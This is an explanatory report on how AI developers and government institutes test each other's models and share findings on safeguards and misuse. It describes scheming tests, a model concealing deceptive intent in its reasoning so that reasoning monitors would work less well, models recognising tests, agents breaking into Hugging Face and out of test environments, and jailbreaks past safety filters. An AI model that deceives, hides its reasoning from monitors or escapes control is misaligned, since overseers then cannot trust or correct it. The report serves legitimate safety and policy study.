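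Some of the weaknesses found in the Claude models were real. Both models were most vulnerable to harmful requests reworded as questions about the past, which o3 resisted better. They also failed on a few forbidden questions asked without any disguise, which OpenAI took as a possible gap in the models' policies. In a separate test, users tried to persuade a model acting as a maths tutor to give away the answer, and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning on.

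The best-known result concerns hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of them. On one set of short questions, both models declined about a third of the history questions, while Opus 4 declined 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%.

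OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often than the Claude models and were wrong far more often. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also invented more. On the short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and both Claude models. This suggests the companies' models differed mainly in their willingness to guess. Whether the Claude models' 70% refusal rate is a fault depends on the use, since a doctor might prefer a refusal to a guess but a quiz player wouldn't. With web access, the models answer almost all such questions correctly.

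OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. It ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. In one, it gave a model an impossible programming task and checked whether the model falsely claimed to have finished. The two companies' models hardly differed overall. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off.

OpenAI learned more from reading the models' reasoning than from the averages. o3 typically wrote plainly that it would lie before doing so, while Opus 4 often avoided any wording that suggested deception, even when it was deceiving. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by monitoring what models write as they reason, and this evidence suggests that the method would have worked less well on Opus 4. Models from both companies also sometimes concluded that they were being tested, which makes their good behaviour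 harder to interpret.

### What each company learned

Neither company named a serious flaw in its models that its own testing had missed entirely. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's findings on misuse and sycophancy generally matched its existing research priorities. The new part was the scenarios, including tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to the press without permission. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's work gave it new evidence on robustness and following instructions, but didn't identify a particular discovery.

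Anthropic found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in its next model, Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported gains on both with GPT-5. These improvements may not have come from the tests, since both companies were already working on these problems and GPT-5 was only weeks from release when the tests ended.

Both companies found flaws in their own tests. OpenAI's grader made mistakes on every model's answers, but more often on Claude's, which tended to redirect users and were harder to grade than flat refusals. Anthropic's main auditor asked models to use software tools by typing commands in a format designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of all conversations, often by saying they were using a tool without doing so. A company that tests only its own models is unlikely to notice that its tests depend on how those models usually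 behave.

### Limits of the design

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with a text-only format for tools, which was harder and less familiar to them than the setup OpenAI had intended. This almost certainly caused the tool errors. Anthropic doubted that the errors changed its results on misuse and sycophancy, but accepted that they complicated the tests of deception and self-preservation. It reported no scores for the latter tests, partly because the auditor often failed to set up the scenario as planned.

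The companies tested only released models, so any warning came after the public had access. Bowman and colleagues found the timing somewhat reassuring, since months of use had made major surprises unlikely. But testing after release also limits the exercise's value as a model for safety checks, because a rival that finds a dangerous flaw at that stage can argue only for a repair, not for delaying the release.

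Each side's choice of tests also left gaps. Both studied what a model was inclined to do, but neither measured how much its answers would really help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. A company could in principle leave out any test on which its own models did badly, and readers would have no way of knowing. Anthropic rated o3 as well as or better than its own models, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

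Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests beyond their specific settings. The exercise did not solve that problem, but running two sets of tests on the same models showed how much the results depended on each company's methods.

### The dispute over OpenAI's access

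Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. No public evidence contradicts them, and they still exchanged results.

The episode still shows a weakness in the arrangement. OpenAI's safety testers depended on a service that Anthropic also sold commercially to OpenAI's other staff. A company that cuts off a rival's commercial access can therefore cut off its safety testers too, even unintentionally. The testers would then need new permission to repeat a test and check whether a flaw had been fixed.

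Disputes over access to models have continued. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. In December it agreed to continue after the companies strengthened the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). This was an ordinary supply contract, but specific rules on outputs would also suit safety testing, because they would ease the fear of adversarial distillation and might make developers more willing to grant access.

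### Whether the practice continued

When the results came out, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for AI companies to test one another's models more widely, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. By December 2026, no frontier developers had published a second exercise.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have come close to another round of testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on 21 September 2026 that the two companies had negotiated one. Lawyers for both sides had worked on a binding agreement earlier in the year, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, which summarised the report. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The Taiwanese news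 site 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* added that the deal excluded unreleased models.

It is unclear whether the companies signed the deal. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether they had done so before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but relied on another outlet's summary of the story. The safest conclusion is that nobody outside the companies knows the outcome.

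The reported terms would have fixed only some of the problems of 2025. A binding contract might have protected the testers from a commercial dispute. The promise about data addressed the fear of copying, but it could also have made results harder to check if testers had to delete the conversations behind a disputed finding. The rival would still have seen nothing before release.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, proposed on 15 September that rival laboratories review one another's models before release. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, praised the idea. Ehsan, who writes for investors, says companies might refuse because the tester would learn exactly where a competitor's model fails, and the competitor would receive a written warning that lawyers could use against it if it released the model anyway. Musk said the liability in that case would be enormous. This liability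 benefits the public because it discourages companies from ignoring warnings, but it also gives them good reason never to ask for a review. Amodei has also worried that such cooperation might break antitrust law.

Another possible explanation for the lack of a follow-up is practical. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought that publishing test materials would reach more developers. Anthropic has published several of its tests, including the blackmail scenarios, so any developer can now run them on an unreleased model without showing it to a competitor. The developer gets tests it did not write, but no outside team examines the model, and the developer can keep a bad result to itself.

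### Evaluators who work for several developers

The independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research do not sell frontier models, so they have less reason to copy one than a competitor does, and they can apply the same method at several companies. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same at his company.

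On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

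OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators receive what each assessment requires, such as unreleased models, training data or talks with researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

| Evaluator and client | Access | Right to publish |
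|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an internal risk team, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | Early stage, more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
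| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

Contracts make it harder for an evaluator with several clients to notice the same flaw at two companies and warn both. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from evaluators because they may also work for other companies and it fears leaks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It may share the architecture after an internal review if the need is great enough. METR's team at Anthropic is also cut off from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

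Suppose METR's team at Anthropic found that a common method of monitoring agents fails in a particular way. METR also assesses OpenAI, which might well use the same method, but METR's staff there would not learn of the failure until METR published it or Anthropic passed it on. The arrangement deliberately prevents METR's teams from sharing such findings with each other, and without it Anthropic would probably have granted much less access.

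Evaluators can share methods more freely than findings. Apollo helped OpenAI design its scheming tests, which OpenAI then ran on Claude. An evaluator that has learned to spot a certain kind of deception at one company can look for it at another without revealing where it learned to do so. Anyone, including Anthropic, can also learn from published reports such as METR's on the Hugging Face incident. METR documented that incident with Redwood Research and then began to investigate cases in which Claude models had broken out of test environments, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

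Confidentiality is also a regulatory requirement. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to using qualified external evaluators, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or no evaluator is available. Those evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A contract could still let an evaluator warn other developers without naming the client or giving technical details, but the terms made public so far don't appear to include such a provision.

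The other difficulty is keeping evaluators independent, since developers choose them and decide how much they see. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids that conflict of interest but still needs funding, and nobody has yet settled how to pay for such work at scale.

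Staff must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Under its contract, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

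### Choices in setting up a test

Access should have its own written agreement, separate from any commercial contract, so that a sales dispute cannot end the test. The agreement should state which models and versions are covered, which filters the owner will relax, whether testers can read the models' reasoning, and how long they may keep the conversations. Banning testers from training on the conversations protects the owner better than requiring immediate deletion, which would destroy the evidence. If the owner will not show an unreleased model to a rival, an independent evaluator can run the rival's tests on it and report back.

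The simplest protection against selective testing is for both companies to run an agreed set of tests on all the models, then add their own. Each should disclose every test it ran, including those whose results it dropped. Before the real runs, the owner's engineers should check that their model works properly with the tester's software. Half a day of checking might have caught most of the tool errors in 2025. People should also read a sample of the automatic grades for each model, because a grader can be accurate on one company's answers and inaccurate on another's.

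The owner should have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out factual errors and write a reply. The tester then decides what to change and publishes the reply beside the findings. Dangerous flaws, such as a working jailbreak for weapons questions, should go to the owner on the day the tester finds them, and to other developers through the FMF if their models may share them.

Both sides should set the publication date before they see any results, because a company with bad results will otherwise find reasons to delay. They should also agree on narrow grounds for redaction, such as instructions that would help an attacker, and let the tester say publicly when a redaction changes what readers can conclude.

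Outsiders can spot some warning signs. A company may announce a partnership without naming the models or giving a date for the report. The tested company may hold a veto, or the evaluator may earn much more from selling it other services. Employees may need a manager's permission to speak to the testers. A report also deserves suspicion if it gives scores without describing failed runs, or if the tester's own models come out best on every measure.

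## Giving government institutes access before release

CAISI and UK AISI test models before public release, which no frontier developer has publicly allowed a rival to do. Their staff have no competing product to improve, and some can use secret information that a company's testers may not see. The institutes also work with several developers, but their ability to act on a weakness that two companies share depends on voluntary agreements with developers and, since mid-2026, on White House decisions.

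### From agreement to release

The process starts with an agreement between one institute and one developer. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memorandums of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A memorandum records what each side intends to do, and courts don't usually enforce it. NIST's May 2026 announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period or any duty to fix problems CAISI finds.

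Someone then has to decide which models the institute sees. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute was to receive major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate procedure for models' hacking ability in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", which its developer may then show to the government early. A model that was exceptional at biology but ordinary at hacking would fall outside this procedure, so government testers would see it early only through an agreement like CAISI's.

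The developer then gives the institute access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators also need the version with full safeguards to test how well they work. If the company keeps training the model after giving access, the released version may behave differently from the one the institute tested.

A model without safeguards can also endanger people outside the test, as UK AISI's own incident showed. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices aimed particularly at organisations that run such models. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies advise testers to give each agent access only to the systems it needs and to use disposable infrastructure where possible. They also advise testers to keep enough of the model and its environment to investigate if something goes wrong.

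The executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A developer that offered only three days would still comply. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks. But the government gets some more time before general release if the developer gives trusted partners access before the public.

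The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) can lend experts to the tests, and CAISI's agreements allow work in classified settings, where evaluators can compare a model's answers with weapons information too dangerous to show the developer. Testing agents is harder because evaluators need the full record of an agent's actions, which the developer has to agree to supply. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that evaluators who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way (Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

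The institute reports privately to the developer, and the developer decides what to change. NIST calls these changes "voluntary product improvements". Ideally, the institute then tests the repaired version. The findings are published last, if at all.

| | CAISI agreements | US cyber procedure under Order 14409 | UK AISI arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
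| Models | Major new models, before and after release | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Advanced models that developers choose to provide |
| Time | No period announced | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No period announced |
| Subject | National security risks, including cyberattack and biology | Cyber abilities | Abilities, misuse and safeguards |
| Results | Private; public assessments stopped in June 2026 | Classified; shared with developers "as appropriate" | Some published |
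| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with both institutes, from testing to repair. CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI built to operate a computer on the user's behalf, before its release and kept attacking it afterwards. It found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, they would have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of the report.

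UK AISI focused on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and switched some of them off so that its testers could examine the others separately. The testers sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes, retrained its filters and changed how it enforced its policies.

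Anthropic let both institutes test successive versions of the filters that screen what users ask Claude and what it answers. The institutes' testers found several ways past the filters, including a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different forbidden questions. Anthropic concluded that blocking that one jailbreak would not be enough and redesigned part of its safeguards.

The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include, so readers can't tell from them how many serious findings went unfixed. The accounts are still good evidence that government testers find flaws that a well-resourced company has missed. But these testers had unusually deep access and worked for months, so a tester who gets a finished model a few days before launch should not expect the same results.

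Both institutes were testing both companies' systems during the same period, but neither company described an institute passing a finding from one company to the other.

### How the American programme changed

The Biden administration created the American institute, which it called the AI Safety Institute, after a 2023 executive order. In late 2024, a few months after Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published a report on each model and warned that limited time and resources had restricted what they could find.

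After President Trump returned to office, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI. CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Public statements don't reveal which terms changed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

CAISI announced its three newest agreements on 5 May 2026 and reported more than 40 evaluations in the same announcement. That count is some evidence of experience, but it doesn't show how many different models CAISI tested, how long it had with each, or how many evaluations led a developer to change anything.

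Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to a review described in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished the executive order. In June, after Trump signed the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the order was being implemented. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

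In May, NIST described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The June order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the new cyber procedure and gave the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role. Some officials complained that a new group would be doing work CAISI already did. Two separate testing operations can easily fail to share what they learn, particularly when one keeps its results classified.

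Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finalised the voluntary cyber framework by early August, weeks after AI agents broke into several companies. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the final terms kept the 30-day limit or which confidentiality rules the agencies had accepted.

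CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, after Trump ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head and had not resumed publishing its safety assessments. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still publishes guidance, such as the October incident response practices it helped write, but outsiders no longer get its findings about particular models.

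### British access and British publication

UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements and has kept publishing its results. It released results on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, in April and May 2026, and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

Rival developers learn from such reports that a certain level of ability is now achievable, which is a reason to test their own next model for it. Because the results come from one institute with no product to sell, they make a fairer comparison than figures each company has produced about itself. A smaller developer can also see which abilities experienced testers consider worth measuring. As with public misuse reports, UK AISI has to leave out details that would help attackers. A report published after a model's release also gives rivals less warning than a private message during testing would.

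Britain's early access to new models became less certain in September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

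Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that, according to a senior US official, the administration wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

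The official's explanation has some logic, since the agencies that run American government networks have reason to want first access to a model that can find weaknesses in them. That doesn't mean an ally's testers must wait until after the public release, and British tests might well find a problem that American tests missed. The policy also can't have been an absolute bar in practice if UK AISI tested Astra before its launch.

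The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He was confident that access would continue but cautioned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

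The episode showed that a British agreement with an American company can lapse at the request of the US government even if neither signatory wants to end it. Institutes outside the United States should assume their access has the same weakness.

### Joint tests by several countries

In November 2024, countries including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and Canada launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model. American, British and Singaporean testers checked its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text.

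They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results, as could the choice of cloud company hosting the model. This makes it hard for one institute to rely on another's score, because a government has to know how the foreign testers set up the model before it can compare their score with its own.

Singapore and Japan led a second exercise, which compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These exercises helped institutes agree on how to test, and let smaller institutes learn from larger ones. They weren't designed to give early warning of a dangerous new model, and belonging to the network gave no country a right to access one. Britain was a member throughout the dispute of September 2026.

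### Whether an institute can tell one developer about another

If CAISI finds a flaw in one company's safeguards and suspects that another company has the same flaw, it may be unclear whether CAISI can warn the second company. According to NIST's announcement, the agreements "support information-sharing", but in context this seems to mean sharing between a company and the government. The executive order permits agencies to share their cyber assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which might cover a warning to a rival. But the order also promises developers nondisclosure and protection of their intellectual property, and an official unsure which provision applies will probably stay silent.

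An institute can more easily use what it knows in its own testing. If its staff learn that a type of attack works on one model, they can try it on the next company's model and report the result as a finding about that model, without saying where the idea came from. This keeps the first company's information confidential and gives the second company a tested flaw instead of an unverified warning. It probably happens to some extent, because testers can't forget what they have learned, but no public evidence shows how often or how quickly. It works only for companies that give the institute access, which in CAISI's case excludes Meta and Amazon.

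General lessons and some test results have reached people outside the company that developed the model, though the examples are modest. The October practices on incidents, which any developer can read, draw on CAISI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. CAISI also published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could test without an agreement because the Chinese company releases them openly.

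The executive order also created a clearinghouse through which the Treasury and other agencies are to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. It is meant to help the owners of ordinary software that AI can now attack. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is a different kind of flaw, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

Encouraging institutes to pass on more information carries risks. Developers give testers models without safeguards because they trust them to keep quiet, and one leak of a company's methods might end the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. But institutes can share a warning without sharing most of the evidence behind it. For example, they can suggest that other developers check whether their filters fail on a certain kind of request,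 which reveals little about whose filters failed first.

### Whether an institute can delay a release

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a model's release. Trump's order expressly provides that its testing provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. A developer can release a model the day after an institute warns that it is dangerous.

Other parts of the US government have more power. On 12 June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable is a version of Mythos with additional safeguards for public use. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that the order barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government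 acted after a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a jailbreak that it said gave Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. That month, the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed its full launch. Altman said he supported extensive testing but didn't like the government "picking the customers".

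So a warning about a safeguard did lead to a halt, through export control law and without any testing agreement. Developers will have learned something from this about the risks of being open. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal, whose article the Hindustan Times carried, that companies might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would find a model risky and slow it down. Such a company could hand over its model later or provide a less capable version.

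Some prospect of delay is still useful, because a company under commercial pressure could otherwise ignore even the worst test result. The problem in June was that nobody outside government could tell what level of risk would trigger a halt or what would end it. If Anthropic was right that its rivals had similar weaknesses, they needed the warning too, but no public account shows that CAISI tried the jailbreak on their models.

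### Time, money and politics

UK AISI did not get access to some models in September because a developer or the White House withheld them. A month earlier, it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted outside their task. Since institutes can lose testing time through their own pauses as well as through withheld access, their published reports should state which planned tests they did not run. Otherwise, readers may mistake a missing test for one that found no problems.

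CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. A centre that size can't examine every important model from five companies in depth. The companies employ far more testers, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The shortage is real, even though OpenAI may also prefer a familiar civilian tester to the NSA. In the meantime, other agencies lend experts through TRAINS and the developers can run routine tests themselves, which costs less and lets the centre concentrate on work that needs classified knowledge.

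The voluntary terms leave other gaps. The Congressional Research Service points out that the cyber procedure will miss models if big developers decline to join or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. Some bills in Congress would require testing before release. Supporters of the voluntary approach, including the White House adviser David Sacks, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment and hinder innovation. Companies have cooperated widely without a legal duty so far, but much of that cooperation depends on the goodwill of a few executives and officials. (SAFA, the industry's planned standards body, would not give government testers any right of access either.)

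CAISI's leadership has changed often. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was forced out as director after four days. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. The Associated Press reported that some critics feared closer White House supervision might politicise the findings or mute them to suit the industry, while others thought being nearer the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders are unlikely to notice altered findings while the assessments stay unpublished.

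The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake by the NSA's director, because the director both oversees the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Their assessments would add time to a review limited to 30 days, though the centres could check the classified benchmark before a model arrives.

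### Terms worth negotiating

An institute setting up access should ask for a minimum number of days to test, starting when the developer delivers a version close to the one it will release. The developer should promise to reply in writing to each serious finding and let the institute test the fix.

The agreement should also specify which officials may see the results and whether they may use them for export control or enforcement. Anthropic's experience makes the second question hard to avoid. A developer may accept the possibility of a halt more readily if it knows who would decide and on what evidence.

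The rest of the industry would benefit most if companies gave institutes advance permission to warn other developers about flaws. After the company has had a short period to fix its own model, the institute could describe the type of flaw to any developer likely to share it, without naming the company or supplying its data. A company that wanted a longer delay would have to give a reason in writing. An institute in Britain or elsewhere should also seek permission to warn its foreign counterparts, since another government may be able to test a model that it can't test this year.

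## Reporting misuse so that others can act on it

Government institutes test what a model could help an attacker do, while developers can see what attackers are already trying, because anyone who misuses a hosted model has to send requests to the company that runs it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish reports of such misuse. Their usefulness depends largely on whether other companies can use them to find the same people on their own systems.

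### From a suspicious request to a published case

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators detect and examine concerning activity, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest examples, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

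Detection can start with an automatic filter, a member of staff or a tip. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request to help write a grant application for work on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. The filter blocked every related exchange, but the work was due to take place at a military institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

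Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. People who hide their identity often reuse servers, templates or working habits. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts but ran the same program on them to produce fake news in fixed batches. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent, and investigators tied them to one Claude account because the sites shared a hosting setup. Some links are much weaker. Two Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN (a service that hides a user's location), but any other customer of that VPN might use it too.

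Stolen API keys make this step harder. An API key is the credential that lets a customer's software use a model, so a thief's requests look like the customer's own. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. A developer that simply bans the account in such a case punishes the customer whose key was stolen.

Judging who is behind an operation involves separate questions, such as where the users are, which organisation they work for and who is paying. Anthropic sometimes states how confident it is in its answers. It had high confidence that an influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, medium confidence that a contractor ran one Chinese monitoring operation, and low confidence that a contractor ran another. For the French agency, it named the company but could not confirm who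 had commissioned the articles.

Users' own words help, but they are not always reliable. Operators in Iran repeatedly told Claude where they worked, and public sources supported this. But Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 had asked its models to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. An investigator who trusted their internal reports would have overestimated what they had done.

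Banning accounts is quick but often not enough. The operator of the virology platform returned within days of being banned. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The ban ended his design work, but the finished system runs on local computers with a local model, so Anthropic can't switch it off.

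A developer also has to report misuse to people who can act elsewhere. Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and industry partners about criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. For many other cases it wrote only that it had shared information "as appropriate", so readers can't tell which victims it told or how soon.

The report's account of a network of dating apps is a good example of giving different recipients the details they need. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. These invented people talked to at least 25,000 real users over two weeks in April 2026. Anthropic published the domains, server address and app names that it believed the studio controlled. It sent details of how the apps got past store reviews directly to Apple and Google, and told the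 other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

### How the four companies' reports differ

OpenAI and Microsoft both began reporting misuse in February 2024, with a joint disclosure about state-linked hackers who were using OpenAI's models. OpenAI then published collections of cases every few months. Since its February 2026 collection, it has mostly published shorter reports on one or two operations. One in early August covered a scam network in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Another, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covered a fake research institute that promoted Russian views. OpenAI was examining the institute's website by 17 July and published its report on 25 August.

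Anthropic publishes its collections less often. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic published three in 2025, in March, August and November, and did not publish another until 10 September 2026. The public may therefore not have learned of an operation that Anthropic disrupted in December 2025 until nine months later.

Google published its first analysis in January 2025, followed that November by Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Updates came out in February and May 2026, and another had appeared by early September. Because Google also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire after a break-in, it can describe attackers who never used its own AI. The May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), draws on Mandiant's investigations as well as on activity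 in Google's Gemini models.

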